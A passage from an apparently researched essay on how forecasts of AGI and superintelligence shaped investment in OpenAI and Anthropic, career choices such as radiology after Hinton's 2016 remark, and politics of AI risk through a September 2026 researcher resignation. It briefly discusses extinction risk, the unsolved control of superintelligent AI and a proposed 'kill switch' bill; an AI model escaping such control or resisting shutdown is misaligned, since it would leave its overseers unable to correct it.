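On either date, the emails show that a forecast shaped a decision. Altman gave his reason at the time and in private, so he was not trying to persuade a jury. He expected AGI to arrive whatever anyone did and concluded that he should help build it. OpenAI had no product or revenue that could have attracted its founders. They feared Google largely because they expected AGI, so rivalry with Google is not a wholly separate explanation. In a later email published on Tech Emails, OpenAI's co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his worry that Hassabis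 could create an "AGI dictatorship".

Musk may also have had less noble motives. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that he had wanted "the keys to the kingdom" and sued only when he failed to get them, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* (2026). The jury rejected his suit in May, Tabios reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The verdict doesn't show how frightened Musk was in 2015, and he could have sincerely feared that a rival would control superintelligence while also wanting to control it. Musk now says that founding OpenAI sped up the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

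Fear of superintelligence brought OpenAI much less money than its founders announced. On Musk's advice, they publicised commitments of $1 billion. According to OpenAI (2024), the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which together make about a seventh of the announced sum. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) puts Musk's share at about $38 million. In February 2016, Altman was asking Musk for $20 million a year for three years.

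OpenAI's leaders decided that donations would never pay for enough computing power, and in 2019 they set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Over dinner in 2022, Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, told Altman and Brockman that he would doubt their language models until one could pass an advanced biology exam. Five months later they showed him GPT-4, which answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, looked on. By October Microsoft was adding the technology to its products, and in January 2023 it announced a further $10 billion. Gates no longer ran the company, so his change of mind didn't decide the investment, but a test result had persuaded him after a forecast had not.

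The two companies later had to define AGI in a contract. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, a leaked agreement defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. OpenAI's charter instead describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which would be much harder to verify than profit.

### An essay and a fund with the same name

Leopold Aschenbrenner's career shows the most direct link between a forecast and private investment. He worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He added up the growth in computing power and the gains from better algorithms between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and expected another leap of about the same size in the next four years. He therefore called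 AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", with superintelligence soon after. He also predicted that companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and power, and warned that China might steal the technology and that nobody yet knew how to control superintelligence.

That year he started an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of the year. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. The fund invested in chip, infrastructure and power companies that would benefit from the spending he had described.

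Investors in a fund named after a forecast presumably know the forecast and take it seriously, but some of Aschenbrenner's backers were already investing in AI and may have been backing a talented acquaintance whom they would have funded without the essay. The fund's gains also don't show that his predicted date for AGI is right. Power producers gain when companies build data centres, whether or not the data centres ever produce AGI, so the fund's investors could profit from other people's belief in the forecast.

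Aschenbrenner therefore gains when more people accept his argument, much as Edward Feigenbaum stood to gain from the Japanese threat he publicised in 1983. But Feigenbaum needed Congress to act, whereas a fund can raise money from a few dozen rich people who agree with its manager.

### What markets have shown

Economists have mostly measured how markets respond to AI products, and doing the same for forecasts is hard. A new model comes out on a known day, but forecasts of AGI appear almost weekly, often in the same interview as news about funding or products, so economists can seldom isolate a forecast's effect by comparing markets before and after it.

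*Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, compared companies by the share of their workers' tasks that generative AI could do. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by about 0.4% a day. This suggests investors saw ChatGPT as useful, but not that they expected superintelligence.

Interest rates offer a better test of that expectation. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that people would save less now if they expected AI to make them much richer soon or to kill them. Borrowers would then have to offer higher interest to attract savings, so long-term interest rates after inflation would rise. They found these rates too low for markets to be expecting either outcome within 30 years.

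In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi looked for changes in that expectation by comparing American bond yields before and after major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. According to the argument, they should have risen if the releases had convinced investors that explosive growth or extinction was closer. There were few releases, and other news moves bond yields too, so the result is suggestive at best.

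Bond yields, which reflect the views of millions of savers, showed no sign that the wider market expected AGI. AGI companies could still raise large sums because a start-up needs only a few rich people who disagree with the market.

### Deep hype

Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, a Catalan scholar of technology, thinks that AGI promises also work differently from ordinary hype, which surrounds a particular product and collapses when the product disappoints. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at a time so distant or vague that nobody can test them now. Investors stay interested for longer because no deadline passes with the promise unmet.

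He lists nine uncertainties that sustain deep hype. Four concern the technology: what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it would make money. The others concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Promoters can use any of them to adjust a promise without withdrawing it. Stories about the future, which he calls "sociotechnical fictions", make these vague promises vivid enough to attract investment. People take the stories seriously because they come from scientists and engineers. The investment then leads to progress and press coverage, which make the stories more believable. Fears of extinction also sustain the hype, in his view, because they make the technology seem important and its makers seem like its natural guardians.

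Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2024), in *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence*, attribute part of the appeal of AI's promise to its vocabulary. The promise sounds clear because everyone thinks they know what "intelligent" and "learning" mean, and it is hard to dispute because experts can't agree on a definition.

Belsunces Gonçalves's main example is OpenAI's funding round of April 2025, in which SoftBank and other investors agreed to put in up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. He argues that investors were paying for a technology that nobody could define. But he worked from public statements by AGI's promoters and didn't ask investors why they had invested. By then OpenAI had one of the world's most popular products, ChatGPT. He says its success blurred the line between fiction and fact, but it could equally have been a sufficient reason to invest.

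He says that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but some forecasters don't fit this description. Legg has kept the same date for more than two decades, and the AI Futures Project publicly grades its own predictions. The writer also says the open letter calling for a pause in AI training came six days after a Senate hearing, but the letter was published in March 2023 and the hearing took place in May. The error is small, but it matters because he is arguing about which statements prompted which events.

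Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder, fits the theory better. Alok Sama, a former SoftBank executive quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025), recalls Son talking "obsessively about AI and the singularity" ten years before ChatGPT, so Son's belief clearly came before any commercial success. But his $40 billion went to OpenAI after ChatGPT, not in the years when Altman was asking Musk for $20 million. His belief probably explains the size of the investment better than its timing.

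### Did AGI take money from something better?

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025), Will Douglas Heaven, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory because it is so flexible that no missed date can refute it. He quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who points out that, unlike AGI, computers and the internet already existed when people called them the future. Heaven argues that the belief draws enormous sums of money and many talented people away from more tangible problems.

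Heaven's charge depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) suggests that technology companies and their financiers, having profited from the pandemic, had plenty of cash by 2022 but nothing obvious to spend it on. Cryptocurrency and the metaverse, a planned network of virtual worlds, had both disappointed, and ChatGPT gave them something new to invest in. If that is right, much of the money would probably have gone to some other speculative technology, and the charge is weak when applied to venture capital.

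His charge is stronger for grants. Vertesi and colleagues say that from 2023 many academics and charities had to present their work as being about AI to get funded, and that funders changed their strategies for fear of being left behind. Foundations and research councils have limited budgets, so funding an AI project often means not funding something else. But Vertesi and colleagues give no figures for how much money moved.

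### Results, revenue and rivals

A few earlier investments provide a rough test of whether forecasts or results attracted investors. The figures come from Metz and colleagues, except for the last two, which come from Belsunces Gonçalves, and Musk's, for which Legum and OpenAI give different totals.

| Date | Investment | Amount | What investors could already see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Thiel's firm in DeepMind | £1.4 million | A pitch |
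| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | $650 million | A program that learned Atari games |
| From 2015 | Musk in OpenAI | $38 million to $45 million | A plan and a list of researchers |
| 2019 | Microsoft in OpenAI | $1 billion | Early language models |
| January 2023 | Microsoft in OpenAI | $10 billion | GPT-4 and ChatGPT |
| April 2025 | SoftBank and others in OpenAI | Up to $40 billion | A hugely popular product with growing revenue |

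The sums rose as the evidence improved. The approach of the forecast date can explain only a small part of the roughly 18,000-fold growth in the investments in the table. Legg's date of 2028 was 18 years away in 2010 and three years away in 2025, so at a discount rate of 15% a year, the same payoff was worth about eight times as much in 2025. Forecasts probably account for most of the early money, which was small but paid for the companies that later produced the evidence.

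Evidence in the form of a curve was especially persuasive. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text fell smoothly as they increased the computing power used to train it, by about 11% for each tenfold increase. Investors could now estimate how much a model would improve for a given amount of spending. The curve didn't show when a model would become useful or generally intelligent, much as Kurzweil's charts of computer speed didn't show progress in software.

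Revenue is stronger evidence because customers pay for what a model can do today. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025.

The chip maker Nvidia's profits partly reflect its customers' expectations about AI. Xinhua's "Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth" (November 2026) reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centres supplied about 93% of that revenue, and many of the companies building them are spending ahead of demand because they expect AI to keep improving. An investor who treats Nvidia's profits as independent proof that those expectations are right counts the same belief twice, as van Lente's interviewee did when he took a researcher's interest in membranes as proof that membranes mattered.

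Competition can drive investment even when nobody is sure that forecasts of superintelligence are right. Google's shares were down 11% three months after the release of ChatGPT, and in 2023 Amazon and Google invested $4 billion and $2 billion, respectively, in Anthropic. Both sell computing power, so they were also backing a large customer. Executives who didn't believe in superintelligence could still have made these investments because they worried about what would happen if a rival got there first.

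### Anthropic's public offering

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion according to "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (Associated Press, November 2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and a 17% rise on the first day took that to roughly $1.75 trillion. An investor who bought at the offer price and wants 15% a year needs the company to be worth about $3 trillion in five years. Strong sales of AI tools might achieve that without superintelligence, but a buyer who expects superintelligence by 2030 would find the price low.

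Some of Anthropic's researchers had been warning that AI might kill everyone, and Jacob Coxon had resigned over it two months earlier. One safety researcher had said that the company believed AI "could kill all humans" within a decade. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the statement had "reverberated throughout Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington" and might complicate the offering. The offering went ahead and broke the record. No one knows what the shares would have sold for without the warnings.

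A warning in a prospectus is less informative than one from a researcher who resigns. American law requires companies that sell shares to describe the main risks, and shareholders can sue over an omitted risk, so company lawyers have every reason to list even unlikely ones. The figure in Anthropic's filing for the share of its code written by Claude is more informative, because the company had no such reason to overstate it.

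Warnings and price swings came close together after Anthropic's listing, but it is unclear whether they were connected. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The shares fell below the offer price within a week of the listing (Thomas Terrats, "Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?", Fortune, December 2026), possibly before the Axios report came out. By 4 December they stood about 45% above the offer price ("OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...", Fortune, December 2026), although nobody had resolved the employees' concerns.

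Anthropic's share price is a poor guide to how seriously investors take the danger of extinction. A shareholder who fears extinction gains nothing by selling Anthropic and buying a supermarket chain, because extinction would destroy both. Smaller dangers, such as lawsuits, a forced pause or a model too risky to sell, would hurt Anthropic much more than the supermarket, so investors who took them seriously would have good reason to pay less for its shares.

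## How forecasts affect careers and hiring

AI companies need skilled people as much as money, and forecasts can influence where those people work. A company may hire the forecaster. Researchers may join a company because they share its view of the future, and students may avoid an occupation that a forecaster expects to disappear. The evidence is best for students, because hospitals and universities keep records of who trains for each occupation.

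### Kurzweil at Google

Google hired Ray Kurzweil as a director of engineering in December 2012. In Speech Technology's *Speech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Google*, Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, praised his inventions in character and speech recognition, including a machine that reads print aloud. Norvig also mentioned Kurzweil's "ambitious, long-term thinking", but not the singularity. Kurzweil was to work on machine learning and language, mainly so that Google's search engine could use the meaning of a text.

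Google therefore had ordinary reasons to hire Kurzweil, and nothing in the announcement suggests that it accepted his date of 2029. In 2018 he co-wrote a post on Google's research blog introducing Talk to Books, an experimental tool that answered questions with sentences from books. The tool fitted his job description and had no obvious connection to the law of accelerating returns. The appointment may have helped his forecasts more than they helped Google, since he could now make them as a senior employee of a leading AI company.

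### Mission and pay at the laboratories

Shane Legg went back to university after reading Kurzweil and then co-founded DeepMind. His is the clearest case of a forecast leading someone into an AI laboratory. The evidence about why other researchers joined DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic is mostly testimony, and little of it is systematic.

Emails from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that, as the company prepared to launch in December 2015, Sam Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to OpenAI's recruits. Altman thought the recruits were all motivated by the mission, but he still proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wanted to go higher, because he expected DeepMind to beat OpenAI unless OpenAI hired the best people.

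It is hard to tell whether researchers join an AI company for its mission or for its computing power and colleagues. Demis Hassabis chose Google over Facebook mainly for its computing power. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so researchers who want to work on them may apply to the same company whether they expect superintelligence, want interesting work or want to be rich.

The mission also gives people a reason to stay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports Jacob Coxon's view that Anthropic's staff understand the dangers but think no rival would be as responsible, so Anthropic should develop the technology first. This reasoning is hard to dislodge because every advance by a rival strengthens it. It also gives staff a convenient justification for keeping a well-paid job, though they may still believe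 it sincerely.

Belief in the danger alone can't explain who joins. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, so many people who hold that view must work elsewhere.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years, or ten at most, AI would outperform these doctors at interpreting medical scans. He compared them to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that the two other AI pioneers on stage did not object. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction,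 but the advice depended on how hospitals work.

Hinton's forecast about radiologists is a better test of a forecaster's influence than hiring at AI laboratories. He publicly named one occupation and gave a date. Independent bodies then counted the choices students and hospitals made each year, and other medical specialties provide a comparison. At an AI company, the forecaster is often the employer, and nobody publishes data on who turned down a job.

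Many medical students said that AI had put them off:

- In the UK, 49% of 484 students at 19 medical schools said they were less likely to consider radiology because of AI, according to Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology*.
- Among 352 students in Thailand the figure was about 28%, in *Attitudes and perceptions of Thai medical students regarding artificial intelligence in radiology*.
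- In the United States, AI discouraged about one in six of 463 students from making radiology a top choice, as HealthManagement's *AI Innovation Scares Medical Students Away From Radiology* reports.
- In *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, only 9.6% of 281 students said they would change their choice of specialty because of AI, and 56.6% said they would not.

Most students asked whether AI makes radiology less attractive did not plan to become radiologists. In Saudi Arabia, Bin Dahmash, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that only 34 of 476 students had it as their first choice. A student set on surgery can say that AI makes radiology less attractive without changing any plans. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty*, a small survey in São Paulo, is more informative because it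 asked students whether they had changed their minds. Of the 101 students, 26 had considered radiology, and 11 of those had dropped it because of AI and seven for other reasons.

The survey questions were also about AI, not Hinton, so students may have been reacting to him, to news of research results or to their teachers. According to HealthManagement's account of the American survey, the medical community was passing on its own negative opinions. A famous remark could therefore have reached students indirectly.

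### What happened to training posts

A Canadian survey found that 16% of students had given up radiology as their first choice because of AI, but HealthManagement's *Growing Student Interest in Radiology Amidst AI Fears* pointed to American training data that conflicted with this finding. New doctors in the United States get specialist training posts through an annual matching system run by the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP).

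Hospitals did not stop training radiologists between 2016 and 2020. NRMP's *Results and Data 2020 Main Residency Match* (2020) lists 1,133 posts in diagnostic radiology for 2016 and 1,113 for 2020. Posts in interventional radiology, in which doctors use scans to guide procedures, rose from 14 to 156. These newer programmes train people in both kinds of radiology, so the fairest measure is the total, which grew by 11%. Posts in all specialties grew faster, by 21%, but nearly half of that growth was in internal and family medicine.

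Applicants are a better place to look for an effect, but the timing does not fit well with the idea that Hinton deterred them. According to *How Competitive Is the Match for Radiology Residency?*, interest among American students had fallen every year from 2009 to 2013, well before he spoke. Futela, Malhotra and colleagues found in *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates* that competition for posts rose sharply between 2016 and 2018, just after his remark, and has followed no consistent trend since.

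Hinton's forecast may have had a delayed effect. American medical school usually takes four years, so a student who heard it in the first year would have applied for a post in about 2020. That year 35 diagnostic posts went unfilled in the main match, the most in any year from 2018 to 2025, according to the Association of Program Directors in Radiology (APDR). City College of New York (2020) also noted that final-year students from MD-granting schools had taken fewer posts each year since 2018. But the 35 posts were about 3% of the total, and by 2023 none went unfilled.

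Some accounts make the slump look much worse than the National Resident Matching Program's figures do. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* says that graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of radiology posts in 2020 because students thought the career too risky. In the matching program's figures, final-year students from MD-granting schools alone filled 660 (67%) of the 990 second-year posts, which made up most of the diagnostic places.

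### Why radiologists kept their jobs

Radiologist employment grew, contrary to the forecast. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports record vacancy rates and an average income of $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. Diagnostic training posts reached a record 1,208 in 2025, and AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site, reports a further increase in 2026.

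Hinton's remark about radiology probably wasn't a self-defeating prophecy, in which a warning scares students away and creates a shortage that raises pay and makes the warning look wrong. Even in 2020, hospitals filled 967 of the 990 second-year posts in diagnostic radiology.

Works in Progress offers better explanations for the failure. An AI tool's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital other than the one that supplied its training data. Regulators hold software that works without a doctor to a strict standard, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover it. Reading scans is also only part of the job, and took up 36% of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. A reader of the article objected that the share must be higher for a typical radiologist, because the rest of the time included meals, as well as teaching and procedures that many radiologists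 never do.

Faster reading can also increase the demand for radiologists. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, doctors got results sooner and ordered more scans. Imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may prove right about reading scans, but his advice to stop training radiologists was still bad. If hospitals had followed it, the United States would have lost more than 1,100 new trainees a year and entered the 2020s with a much worse shortage.

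### Students' choices since 2025

Radiology applications have started to fall again. According to APDR, 15.5% fewer people applied for diagnostic posts in the 2026 round than in 2023, compared with a fall of only about 2% across all specialties. Capable chatbots spread in those years, so fear of AI may have returned. But 2023 was also an unusually competitive year, which may have discouraged later applicants. Programmes had also begun letting applicants flag the places they most wanted, which reduced speculative applications.

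A 2026 survey of 401 Canadian medical students and residents, described by RT Medical, suggests that AI now has a modest influence on their choice of specialty. Only 2.5% said it had been "extremely influential", and 57% reported a slight or moderate influence.

Nearly a third of American college students were changing their career plans because of AI, according to an August 2026 survey for the broadcaster CNBC (Stillman, 2026, *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI*). In *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026), 84% of respondents at Dartmouth College said AI was changing the nature of jobs in their chosen field rather than eliminating them. Dartmouth (2026) also surveyed 1,003 students nationally and reports that they didn't expect a "jobpocalypse". These findings are compatible, since a student may change plans to suit a changing occupation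 without expecting it to disappear.

Students have concerns besides AI. *Passion vs. paycheck* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) lists the cost of student loans and a weaker job market alongside fear of AI as reasons for choosing subjects with better prospects. *As AI Changes How Students Approach College, Old Challenges Persist* (Flaherty, 2026) reports a survey in which AI made some students anxious and empowered others, while money and mental health continued to hold many back.

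A prophet's influence is hard to find in these figures. Students use chatbots and hear from friends who can't find work, so many would worry even if no famous person had ever made a forecast. There is also no single remark whose effect could be traced, as there was for radiology in 2016. A survey could help by asking students whose forecasts they had heard and when they changed their plans.

### People who left

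Predictions of superintelligence have also led people, including Hinton and Coxon, to leave AI companies. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticising the company, although he believed that refusing would cost him his shares. His willingness to lose them is stronger evidence of conviction than what a recruit says in a job interview.

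Some of those who left kept building AI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, which gave worried researchers a new place to work and OpenAI a new competitor. OpenAI had similarly begun as an alternative to Google.

Many more concerned employees have stayed than resigned. In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI, whereas Nolan counts only "several" public resignations over the past few years. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote after Coxon resigned that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If he is right, fear of the technology does not generally make people leave. Senior staff may believe they can do more good from inside, and they also have the most pay and influence to lose.

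## How warnings from prominent people changed the politics of AI risk

People who leave AI companies to warn the public usually want governments to act. That requires reporters to cover the warning, lawmakers to respond to the coverage, and officials to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done. Prominent people have started this process at least three times: between 2014 and 2018, in 2023, and in September 2026.

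### Famous outsiders, 2014 to 2018

In December 2014 the cosmologist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about the new software he used to speak, which was the main subject of the interview. Two months earlier, Elon Musk had said that AI was probably our biggest existential threat. In January 2015 Bill Gates said he didn't understand why some people weren't concerned.

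In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) arranged prominent people's warnings about AI by date and followed them from the press into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos called these people "expanding experts", meaning they had undeniable expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI, and found that AI specialists were largely missing from the debate.

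That fits Hawking better than some of the people around him. He had made the same case in the Independent in May 2014 with three co-authors, including Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook, but the headline named only Hawking.

Officials discussed the long-term risks of AI but mostly set them aside. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament, warned in a draft report on robotics that AI might one day threaten humanity's capacity to "ensure the survival of the species". Parliament cut this warning from the version it adopted in February 2017, keeping only a remark that AI could surpass human intellect in the long term. In October 2016 a committee advising the Obama White House concluded that worries about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". It is also unclear how much Hawking or Musk influenced Delvaux. Her report opens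 with Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robots, all much older than the two men's warnings.

### Why frightening stories spread

Fiction has long helped forecasts spread. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) recalls that in 1923 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane predicted pregnancy outside the body by 1950. His friend Aldous Huxley mocked the idea in *Brave New World*, and the satire made Haldane's vision famous.

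Audétat argues that sociologists of expectations have paid too little attention to popularity. The more popular a vision is, the harder it is for funders and officials to ignore, whether the public is enthusiastic or worried. He draws on Ulrike Felt's comparison of press coverage of new superconducting materials in four countries in the late 1980s. Coverage depended more on who needed attention than on where the science happened. American physicists were short of money and used their press coverage to bargain with funders, and American newspapers wrote about dreams of new technology and a race with Japan. Swiss newspapers stuck mostly to technical detail, although an important discovery had come from a laboratory in Zurich.

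Warnings about AI have an advantage in this competition because audiences already know the story from fiction. Hawking's Independent article began with *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine, then in cinemas. But popularity only makes officials pay attention, and they may respond in a way the speaker never wanted. A frightening story can start a race to build a technology as easily as it can stop one. In another of Audétat's examples, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic war encouraged the physicist Leo Szilard to continue his work and to warn that someone had to build an atomic bomb before the Nazis did.

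### Two letters and a departure in 2023

The people who warned about AI in 2023 knew the field much better than their predecessors. On 22 March, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Musk, who had registered a new AI company two weeks earlier. They asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did.

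On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it.

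Politicians repeated these warnings. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, Richard Blumenthal read out Sam Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of its effect on jobs. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address in September. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in October, days before he hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm.

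These quotations show that the warning reached the politicians, but not that it changed their decisions. Sunak's government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April, before Hinton left Google and before the extinction statement was published. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May and announced the summit two weeks later, so private conversations may have mattered as much as the public letters. ChatGPT would have put AI on the political agenda even without the warnings.

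President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had given Biden more to worry about. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### A resignation in September 2026

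On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher little known outside the industry, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for several.

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not say it was fake. His argument was narrower than many summaries of it. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems.

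The next day Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the risk at more than 10% within a decade and admitted that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, said recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

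Hubinger's 10% figure became more alarming as people repeated it. It covers the decade to 2036, but Coxon had written of "the end of the decade", and some commentators combined the two into a 10% chance of extinction by 2030.

On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk echoed him. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but paddo notes that Amodei also published a plan to keep building.

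### The administration's reply

A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser and a technology investor, had already blamed AI alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he and his fellow podcast hosts now suggested the outcry was a coordinated "psyop", tied to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. Sacks also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

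A week earlier, Coxon had answered the most obvious suspicion, that he was promoting a company about to sell shares to the public. He had left Anthropic after about four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. This is a good answer, but it doesn't exclude a political motive or advance planning with colleagues. Sacks needed evidence of those, and how quickly Coxon's colleagues supported him is not enough. Hubinger and Marks could just have agreed with a post that many people they knew were reading.

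Trump answered on Monday 14 September with six posts on his network, Truth Social. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared fears of AI to climate change and to the investigation of his links with Russia. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) records him saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that America must not lose the AI race to China. He attacked Amodei by name and asked why AI companies would want rules that would bankrupt them.

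Trump's and Sacks's explanations are hard to reconcile. Sacks's theory works only if the leading companies expect to profit from the panic, for example because strict rules would hurt their open-source competitors more. Trump, however, thought the rules would ruin those companies.

Not everyone in the president's government shared his view. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) describes an administration quietly split over whether to rein in AI.

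### What Congress did

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's post. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, lists their proposals:

- The Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress on AI.
- Senator Bernie Sanders announced a forthcoming bill, with Representative Greg Casar, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
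- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI with members from both parties.
- Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill that would make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems.

Lieu was already one of the most vocal House Democrats on AI regulation, and two parties seldom agree on a bill in three days, so the post probably gave him an audience for a proposal he already had. The political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern in the 1980s, with advocates keeping solutions ready for years until an event makes others want one.

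The warnings had much less effect on the people who controlled the legislative timetable. The House had only four working days left before the November election. Its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on a bill about data centres and gave no sign of wanting anything broader. Many Democrats spoke of taking up AI in 2027 if they won a majority.

Some lawmakers weren't persuaded. The senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that extreme predictions usually undermine the person making them. This lawmaker still supported a select committee, because its members could learn about AI so that other members' staff didn't have to. Counting the select committee's supporters would therefore overstate how many believed the warning.

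### What the public believed before and after

Many Americans feared extinction from AI before Coxon spoke, and poll results vary widely with the wording of the question. Polls from late September therefore may not show that he and his colleagues frightened the country.

YouGov found in 2023 that 46% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. By the end of 2024 the figure was 36%, MarketingProfs reports. It rose again during 2025. In October 2025, 53% told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Yet in a poll from early June 2026, only 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

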